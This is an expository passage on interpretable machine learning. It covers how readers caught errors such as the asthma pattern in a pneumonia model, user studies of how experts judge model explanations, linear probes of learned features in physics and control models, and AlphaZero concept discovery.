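### How readers found two errors

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia tree comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could be treated outside hospital. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But nobody could understand how the networks made their predictions. A less accurate method produced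 if–then rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients.

The rule reflected the more aggressive treatment these patients had received, usually in intensive care. In his lecture slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with a history of asthma often seek care sooner.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to remove this pattern, but they did not know what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive more aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that they were at low risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

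Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet checked.

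Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model correct for insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get. In Caruana's view, the model needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment, because they need to know what would happen without that care.

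Repairing the model also takes medical judgement. Deleting the asthma term stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but leaves out the much higher risk that patients with asthma face if they stay at home. An expert can redraw the term to include this risk, but has to decide how high to set it. The data are little help because hospitals gave most of these patients intensive care, and could not ethically withhold it to measure the risk without treatment.

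Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in their diabetes tree, which imitates a more complex model trained on patient records. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a low risk for anyone with one of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and a high risk for everyone else. A physician told them these diagnoses have no known relationship with diabetes and, after examining the tree, suggested that the diagnoses were a sign that a patient had recently seen a doctor.

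The reasoning went through similar steps in both cases:

| Step | Pneumonia | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected sign | Asthma lowers the risk of dying | A nail infection lowers the risk of diabetes |
| Possible mechanism | Patients with asthma receive better care | Patients with another diagnosis have seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes |
| Evidence for the mechanism | These patients usually went straight to intensive care | Patients with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one |
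| Danger | The hospital withholds the care that kept them alive | A prevention programme drops people who still need it |

The comparison of doctor visits was a good test because people who have seen a doctor are probably sicker, so one would normally expect the opposite result. But it supports only part of the physician's explanation. If some people see a doctor only once they have symptoms of diabetes, those with no previous visit would have a higher risk even if doctors gave no preventive advice.

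The physician also needed an explanation that showed the pattern. None of the diagnoses in this part of the tree was among the complex model's 40 most influential features. Abdominal pain had almost no correlation with high risk across all patients (0.008), but the correlation was −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. A chart of feature importance would therefore have hidden the pattern, whereas the tree showed both the diagnoses and which patients they mattered for.

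### When a mechanism comes too easily

People can often think of a mechanism for a pattern, whether or not it is the right one. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They also considered that the second jump might be an artefact, and proposed training the model on other samples to see whether the jump persisted.

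Another odd curve did reveal something about the data. The model seemed unable to distinguish between heart rates from 40 to 120, and when Caruana and colleagues looked at the records, they found no patients in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated these rates as normal and entered them as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists would investigate such oddities or explain them away. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, along with tools that show how it works. For 10% of the high earners in the data, the researchers had replaced the person's age with 38, the average. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made the predicted chance of a high income spike at 38.

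Only four of the 11 expressed any confusion or suspicion about the spike. One of the others wasn't sure why 38 had the strongest effect, but decided that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another concluded "All's good!" after running statistical tests on the data and finding the same pattern the tool had shown.

That participant checked the data, but the check could not have revealed the error because the spike was in the data too. Similarly, comparing death rates would only have confirmed that patients with asthma died less often. To find either error, someone has to investigate what produced the pattern, for example by looking at where patients received treatment or counting how many high earners are exactly 38.

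The researchers had built five other problems into the task, and participants found an average of 2.5 of the six. Ten of the 11 realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today. Only one noticed that the data used three different names for federal employees. Even so, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but about as confident in the explanations, and no more likely to mention suspicions or rate the model unready for use. One of them reasoned that the listed features, such as being married, working full-time and having a college education, indicate a high income, "which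 makes actual sense".

About two-thirds of survey participants rated the model as closer to ready than not. Those with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower ratings, though one participant with only two months' experience noticed the age spike and worried about it. These findings concern knowledge of models, not domain knowledge. Most people have some idea of what affects income, and the survey did not compare participants to experts on earnings.

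### Detecting errors or judging plausibility

These results could mean that experts detect errors because they know how the domain works. They could also mean that experts accept whatever looks plausible and reject the rest, including relations that are surprising but true. The asthma case fits both explanations, because the pattern looked wrong and was wrong for the hospital's purpose. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to test experts on errors that look plausible or true relations that look implausible.

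*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) provides some of the best evidence that familiarity with a domain helps people detect errors. Ford and Keane showed 96 English speakers handwritten numerals that a neural network had classified. Half were the familiar numerals 0 to 9, and half were numerals from Kannada, an Indian script. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every numeral with its label. Each classification came with three similar images from the training data as an explanation. The network was wrong in 9 of the 21 cases in each set.

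| | Familiar numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications recognised as correct | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Errors recognised as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of explanations for correct classifications (out of 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for errors (out of 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Time spent on an error | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The percentages leave out neutral answers, which were more common for correctly classified Kannada numerals than for correctly classified familiar ones. Since the same people judged both sets, differences in intelligence or motivation can't explain the results. Someone who reads a script knows how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one, and people apparently don't learn this from three examples. They also missed far more of the Kannada errors, although they spent no longer on them than on errors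 in familiar numerals.

The experiment shows that familiarity helps people judge classifications, but it doesn't show that familiarity helps them use explanations, because every participant saw explanations. Ford and Keane cite an earlier study of familiar numerals that included a group without explanations. In that study, people who saw similar examples as explanations judged errors to be less wrong than people who didn't, though they still recognised them as errors.

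Recognising numerals also differs from the medical cases because a person who reads a 7 knows the right answer and can compare it with the network's, while a doctor examining a pneumonia model doesn't know which patients will die.

An experiment by Dikmen and Burns (2022), which Ford and Keane describe, comes closer to this situation. Participants with no expertise in investing received advice from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who were also told why each factor mattered to an investment made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted the assistant less. This supports the view that domain knowledge helps people resist bad advice, though these participants might also have become more cautious in general.

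### Having the knowledge and using it

People don't always use what they know when a model suggests an answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on this with 3,800 online workers in the United States. Participants saw eight facts about each of a series of New York apartments and estimated its price with the help of a linear model. The model used either all eight facts or only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and participants either could or couldn't see its weights. The versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model looked.

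In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict before seeing its answer. These are their average errors:

| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

People were best at simulating the small, clear model. But they followed its predictions no more closely than those of the eight-feature model whose workings were hidden, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model.

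The first experiment used two unusual apartments to test whether people could correct a large mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

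In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated each price themselves before seeing the model, and showing the weights did no harm. Goldstein and colleagues suspected that the weights had earlier distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and that estimating first had drawn their attention to it. They tested this on 800 more people, half of whom saw a warning that an apartment was unusual. The table shows the average estimates. The model's prices were too high, so lower estimates mean that people corrected them better.

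| Apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms | Weights visible, no warning | Weights hidden, no warning | Weights visible, warning | Weights hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

With a warning, the difference between participants who saw the model's weights and those who didn't was no longer statistically significant. The warning didn't give the correct price, so participants must have had enough everyday knowledge to correct the model once they paid attention. The first two experiments also support this, since people without a model made larger errors than people with one on ordinary apartments, but smaller errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

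The researchers could see from the visible weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. A readable model may therefore help someone who inspects it for faults but distract someone who uses it to make repeated decisions. All the participants were laypeople, so the experiments can't show whether an estate agent would have noticed the problem with bathrooms sooner.

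### What doctors look for in an explanation

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) found evidence that experts rely on plausibility in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each explanation highlighted part of an image and had a faithfulness score. The score was the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation's simple model roughly matched the classifier's output. The researchers made up both the highlighting and the scores, which were either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05.

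One task was to distinguish two lung conditions on X-rays, which doctors can do and most students can't. In another, the students were the experts, because they had learned to tell male monarch butterflies from females and the doctors hadn't.

Participants rated the model from −2 (reject it) to +2 (recommend it). The table shows how much the average rating rose when the explanation highlighted the relevant area rather than an irrelevant one, and when it was faithful rather than unfaithful.

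| Participants | Relevant area, faithful explanation | Relevant area, unfaithful explanation | Faithfulness, relevant area | Faithfulness, irrelevant area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors judging X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students taught about butterflies | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students judging X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors not taught about butterflies | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

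Doctors have good reason to trust a model more if a faithful explanation shows that it relies on the diseased part of the lung, so their result in the first column is not a sign of bias. In the second column, an explanation with a faithfulness score of 0.05 reveals almost nothing about the model, so it shouldn't matter which area it highlights. Yet doctors still gave models 1.11 points more if the highlighted area looked right. One doctor wrote that matching the heat map to known disease was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

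Students who had just learned about butterflies behaved much like the doctors, so this tendency doesn't require years of professional training. It may appear as soon as people have a belief to compare an explanation with.

Han and colleagues also concluded that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four effects of faithfulness on laypeople was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and neither of the two effects in the X-ray tasks was. By contrast, all the effects of highlighting a relevant area were significant among people who knew the domain. The doctors may also have given some weight to faithfulness when the area looked right, since the difference of 0.82 points narrowly missed significance in this small sample.

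More recent work suggests that clinicians make similar comparisons in practice. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the development of an AI system that estimates a patient's risk of a medical condition. The developers expected clinicians to want technical explanations of how the system worked, but clinicians wanted to see which snippets of a patient's data the system had flagged, so they could judge each prediction. One said, "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees." This is a sensible way to look for errors, but it depends on whether the flagged snippets determined the prediction.

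Researchers can build the same preference into their measurements. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes a study that scored explanations by whether they contained all the evidence clinicians considered significant. An explanation would not score higher for showing that the pneumonia model treats asthma as protective, since clinicians would be unlikely to name asthma as evidence of low risk.

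Plausibility isn't always enough for experts, however. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts rated AI-generated explanations as reasonably plausible, understandable and complete, but were reluctant to use them to explain decisions to colleagues. They didn't know how reliable the explanations or how certain the predictions were, and they found the explanations too general for the case at hand. So at least some experts look for the kind of information that doctors in Han and colleagues' study appeared to neglect.

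Experts may still miss a model's errors when making a diagnosis. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recounts a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they received a biased AI's predictions with explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. Medical training therefore wasn't enough to protect them from the biased advice, though the study doesn't show that the explanations did harm, because this figure covers the predictions and explanations together.

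### Are a model's surprises usually true?

It is hard to say how often experts dismiss real discoveries, because none of these experiments tested whether experts reject a relation that is surprising but known to be true. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with made-up income predictions, people who saw the real feature labels often rejected predictions that conflicted with their intuitions, but there were no correct answers to check their judgments against.

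A different question is how often the surprises in a model turn out to be real. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this with an AI auditor instead of human experts. They trained eight models on patients from a large stroke trial in the 1990s to predict death or dependency. They then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each:

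- a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated
- an established risk factor with its effect reversed
- a sudden jump in risk above an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke

The language model GPT-6 Astra examined all 32 models three times, without knowing that some contained planted flaws. It could see only their predictions for patients it made up. It found the planted flaw in 69 of its 72 examinations of the flawed models, so it didn't simply accept every prediction.

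The study can't show how much medical knowledge contributed to this result. A reversed risk factor looks wrong only to someone who knows its usual direction, but a program can find a sudden jump without information about what the feature means. Liu and Yang also wrote a simple script that checked for the three kinds of flaw, using a list of established risk factors, and it found all 24. A program can therefore do much of the checking once experts have written down what they expect, though only for the kinds of flaw that its programmers anticipated.

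The language model also raised many false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had chosen in advance. Most of the problems that failed were present in the models it reviewed but too small to count, and 15% of the 1,089 were not there at all.

Liu and Yang also asked the language model for relationships that would surprise a doctor. It listed 601 in the eight original models, but only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. Of the listed relationships that also passed a test on the training data, 33% held, about the same as the 30% for a standard statistical search.

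A doctor who dismissed all 601 surprises would have been right about most of them but wrong about the 66 or so that held up. Some of the others may have been real but too weak to detect. Scepticism towards surprising relations is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't justify rejecting them without a test.

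## What can people make of features that have no established meaning?

A reader can judge a linear controller's weights when its inputs are a pole's angle and a cart's speed. But many controllers start from camera images or dozens of sensor readings, which a neural network condenses into a shorter list of numbers. These learned features have no names. The rule that uses them may still be short, as in the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree that tests only the features F1 to F16.

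### A short rule on unnamed features

Take the two pole terms of the cart-pole controller derived earlier, 35.4·θ + 11.3·ω, where θ is the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity. Suppose a network has turned these quantities into the learned features h1 = θ + ω and h2 = θ − ω. The same terms then become

```
23.35·h1 + 12.05·h2
```

The rule is as short as before, and its output is unchanged in every situation. But the reader can't tell from either weight how strongly the controller reacts to a lean, and dividing one weight by the other no longer gives a prediction time. Another training run could mix the angle and velocity differently and produce different weights for the same behaviour. Weights on correlated features can also change without much effect on a model's predictions, but in that case the reader at least knows what each feature measures.

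A learned feature can also be something an engineer would recognise. If h1 were θ + 0.32·ω, the two terms would combine into 35.4·h1, and h1 would be the pole's predicted angle 0.32 seconds ahead. The expression 35.4·h1 doesn't show this, so the reader has to find out how h1 depends on the angle and velocity, and know why that combination is useful. In a real network, writing out h1 in full rarely helps, because computing it may take millions of operations on the pixels of an image.

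### Interpretability and explainability in physics

The reader here lacks both interpretability and explainability, as Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define them in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. Interpretability is the ability to understand or approximate how a model reaches its output, and explainability is the ability to connect that understanding to existing knowledge of the field. For example, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether its constant has the true value or is simply 1, because the form of the law is the same. But only someone who knows about real gravity can tell which value is right.

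One of their examples is about halos, the clumps of dark matter that galaxies sit in. Astronomers use a short formula with a few adjustable numbers to describe how a halo's density changes with distance from its centre. The formula is interpretable because they know how each number changes the curve. But they often set these numbers by fitting the formula to simulations, and they can't explain why the density follows this curve. Density and distance are familiar quantities, so the example shows that a model can lack an explanation even when all its features have good labels.

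Broniatowski used these terms in almost the opposite way, with "explanation" for the mechanism behind an output and "interpretation" for its meaning. Readers of both literatures need to check which sense a writer intends.

Gambhir and colleagues argue that explainability always requires some interpretability, because people have to identify a part of a model before they can relate it to anything they know. But a model can be interpretable without being explainable. For example, researchers can look at which patterns in an image make a network's features respond, but they often struggle to match those patterns to physical quantities.

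### Attaching meaning afterwards

In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) describe interpretation as translating what a model has learned into language that people understand. They write that a researcher who already suspects that a network has learned a certain concept can usually check this easily, but that discovering an unknown concept is harder.

The most common tool for verifying is the linear probe, a linear model that tries to predict a known quantity from learned features. To find out whether a network's features contain the angle of a pole, a researcher would

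1. run the network on many images for which the true angle is known, and record the learned features each time
2. fit a linear model that predicts the angle from those features
3. test the linear model on images that played no part in the fitting.

With the features h1 = θ + ω and h2 = θ − ω, the probe would recover the angle perfectly as θ = 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2, although neither feature is the angle. Researchers keep the probe simple so that it reads out information the network has already made accessible instead of computing the answer itself.

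Researchers can also start from a learned feature and measure how much information it shares with each of several known quantities. Gambhir and colleagues report that astrophysicists have done this with networks that compress a halo's density profile into a few numbers. Another option is to change an input slightly and see which learned features and outputs change.

### A nuclear plant controller with separated features

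*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) applies the nudging approach to a controller for a simulated nuclear power plant. The controller adjusts the plant's output to electricity demand by adding boron to the reactor's water or diluting the boron already there. Boron absorbs neutrons, which slows the chain reaction. An existing program makes these decisions well but has to solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it.

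The network receives 14 variables that change slowly, such as boron concentration, and 8 that change fast, such as the power in different parts of the core. It also receives 30 numbers for outside conditions known in advance, such as power demand. It processes the three groups separately, computing 14 learned features from the slow variables, 12 from the fast ones and 38 from the outside conditions. An ordinary network would mix all 52 inputs into one list of learned features.

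They then measured how strongly each learned feature responds to each input, and how strongly the controller's output responds to each learned feature. Boron concentration and the fast variables accounted for most of the output. This makes physical sense, because the controller acts directly on the boron, and both the quantity it is designed to reduce and the safety limit it must stay within depend only on the fast variables. The pattern was also much clearer in the version with separate groups than in the one with mixed features.

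Readers can tell which group a learned feature belongs to, but only because the builders imposed the separation, much as other developers build experts' vocabulary into a model from the start. The 12 features computed from the fast variables still have no individual names. Beja-Battais and colleagues judged the sensitivity maps themselves and did not ask plant operators to read them.

A sensible map also doesn't guarantee safe control. The researchers ran each controller in 1,000 simulations of 48 hours:

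| Controller | Average difference from the expert program's commands | Runs that always stayed within the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network with mixed features | 0.80% | 94.1% |
| Network with separate groups | 0.78% | 97.8% |
| Separate groups, with less overlap between features | 0.68% | 95.3% |
| Expert program | 0% | 100% |

The network that imitated the expert most closely broke the limit more than twice as often as the one with ordinary separate groups. Beja-Battais and colleagues therefore recommend against letting any of these networks run the plant alone. When they used the network's output only as a first guess for the expert program, every run with separate groups stayed within the limit, and the guess cut calculation time by about 15%.

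### A world model that matched the physics in one task

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. A planner can use it to simulate many sequences of actions and pick the one that ends closest to a goal. In *Hamiltonian JEPA*, Zoabi, Ali and Wolf (2026) trained such a model on video frames and recorded actions, without giving it positions or speeds. The model condenses each frame into a list of 32 to 192 numbers, depending on the task, and the planner compares these lists with the list for an image of the goal.

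Zoabi and colleagues borrowed the model's structure from mechanics. The model predicts each change as the sum of an action part and a passive part, which represents how the scene would develop by itself. The passive part combines motion that conserves energy with damping, which removes energy. Training did not require any of these parts to correspond to real energy or friction, so the researchers then used linear probes to check whether they did.

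They used three tasks: PushT, in which the controller pushes a block to a target position; Reacher, the two-jointed arm described earlier; and OGB-Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. The first two columns show how much of the real physical change each part could predict, and the last shows how much of the physical state the whole list of numbers could predict.

| Task | Passive part | Action part | Whole list |
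|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| Reacher | 35% | 3% | 51% |
| OGB-Cube | 27% | 32% | 56% |

In PushT, the parts seem to match physical roles. Damping was more than four times as strong as the motion that conserves energy, and it tended to increase with speed. Zoabi and colleagues consider this consistent with pushing a block, where friction quickly uses up energy.

However, the high percentages are weaker evidence for separate roles than they seem. If the passive part and the action part can each predict 88% of the same physical change, their predictions must largely overlap. Both parts clearly carry information about the motion, but a part that represented only the effect of the action should not also predict nearly everything else.

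In the other two tasks, individual parts of the list matched physical change poorly, but some probes of the whole list were almost perfect. The correlation between the probe's estimate and the true value was 0.999 for the fingertip's position in Reacher. In OGB-Cube, it was 0.997 for the position of the robot's hand and 0.989 for that of the cube. The model had therefore learned these positions, but it spread the information across the list instead of giving each part a recognisable meaning.

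These correlations are also the highest in those tasks. The same kind of probe reached only 0.59 for joint positions in Reacher and 0.43 for joint speed in OGB-Cube. Someone who saw only the three high figures would overestimate how much of the physics the probes could recover.

### Readable does not mean used

A probe can find only quantities that someone thought to look for. Suppose researchers probe a diabetes model for age, weight and cholesterol and find all three. They might conclude that they understand its features, even though the model also relies on whether a patient has recently seen a doctor. They could test for this only if they already suspected it, which would require knowing how patients and clinics behave.

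Finding a quantity in a network's features doesn't show that the network uses it either. If a camera filming the cart and pole also captures a clock on the wall, a probe might recover the time from the features even if the controller doesn't use it. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a network trained on jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in an accelerator. A probe may find a jet's mass in the network's features even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Failing to find a quantity is inconclusive too, because the researchers may have trained the probe poorly.

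Zoabi and colleagues tested directly what their planner used in PushT, the task in which the physics was easiest to read. They split the list of numbers at the end of each candidate plan into two parts. The first was what a linear model could reconstruct from the known physical variables, such as the position of the block, and the second was everything left over. They then ranked the plans with each part alone:

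| Part used to rank the plans | Rank correlation with the planner's own ranking | Share of the planner's top plans recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Known physical variables | 0.66 | 38% |
| Everything left over | 0.997 | 89% |

The leftover part almost fully determined the planner's choices. A reader who explained those choices by the block's position, because a probe could find it, would have been largely wrong. The leftover part could still contain physical information, such as nonlinear functions of the same positions, which a linear reconstruction misses, or physical quantities that nobody probed for.

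Another test is to change a learned feature. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied large networks trained on video, using clips of a rolling ball. A probe could read the ball's direction of motion very accurately. But when the researchers tried to change the direction by shifting the network's features along the single combination that a probe used, it hardly changed and was still more than 80° from their target. They came within half a degree only by adjusting dozens of independent combinations together, so an engineer looking for one number that means "direction" would not find it in such a network.

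The same networks could also distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. The features that revealed direction of motion and those that revealed impossible events overlapped no more than random sets would. Someone who knows mechanics might have expected more overlap, since an object that suddenly reverses breaks the laws of physics. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the networks don't work like a physics engine, which would calculate a few quantities and reuse them for every question. Knowing physics can therefore help a person decide what to probe for and still mislead them about how the network reaches its answers.

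The adjustments changed the direction that a probe reads from the features, but they don't show what the network would have done differently as a result, which a controller's user would care about most.

### Can a model teach people a concept that has no name?

If a model performs better than any person, some of its features may represent things that people have no word for. Chess is a good place to look for such features. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. The deeper layers may represent the game in ways that human vocabulary doesn't cover, or they may contain the familiar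 concepts in a form that the probes couldn't read.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find new concepts and teach them to people. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. A journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, because a network's internal numbers can be combined in so many ways. The researchers narrowed the search in three steps:

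1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a weighted combination of its internal numbers that was consistently higher for the preferred ones. Each such combination was a candidate concept.
2. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the candidate. They kept the concept only if this helped the weaker version find the right moves in new positions.
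3. They discarded candidates that human games already expressed well.

The second step filters out combinations that happen to fit the data but contain nothing another player could learn. The third makes the concept more likely to be new to people. The researchers also tested whether strengthening a concept inside the network changed how the network played. This test addresses whether the network uses the concept, which a probe alone doesn't show.

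A concept that remains after these steps is still only a list of weights, with no definition in words, so Schut and colleagues taught such concepts to four top grandmasters by example. The grandmasters first solved puzzles on their own that illustrated several concepts, then studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

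All four grandmasters did better after the lesson, by 6 to 42 percentage points. If the puzzles were divided equally among the three stages, each test had only 12 to 16 puzzles. The smallest gain would then be one extra puzzle out of 16, and the largest would be five out of 12. If each one had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance about 6% of the time.

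All four also received the lesson, so there was no comparison group. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, easier puzzles in the last stage, or a general sense of the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help separate these explanations from learning a particular concept. Schut and colleagues also describe one case where the teaching worked and one where it failed.

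Even so, the study suggests how people might learn from features without established meaning. The grandmasters received no labels, but they had enough domain knowledge to see what a surprising move threatened and compare it with the move they would have played. A beginner shown the same solutions would probably see only a list of moves, as the alien in Chen and colleagues' thought experiment sees only a string of symbols.

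Scientists hope to learn from models in the same way, but usually no one can tell them which answers are right. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that fits data on gravity with Newton's formula plus a small extra term. A physicist in Newton's time could have decided that the formula was too complicated, trusted the program less, or suspected that Newton's theory was incomplete. The last would have been correct, since general relativity predicts an extra term of this form.

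They recommend deciding in advance what would count as an error and what would count as a discovery, to guard against explaining such results away. They credit machine learning with new insights into how dark matter halos form, but say explainable models have "not yet" explained anything new in high-energy physics.
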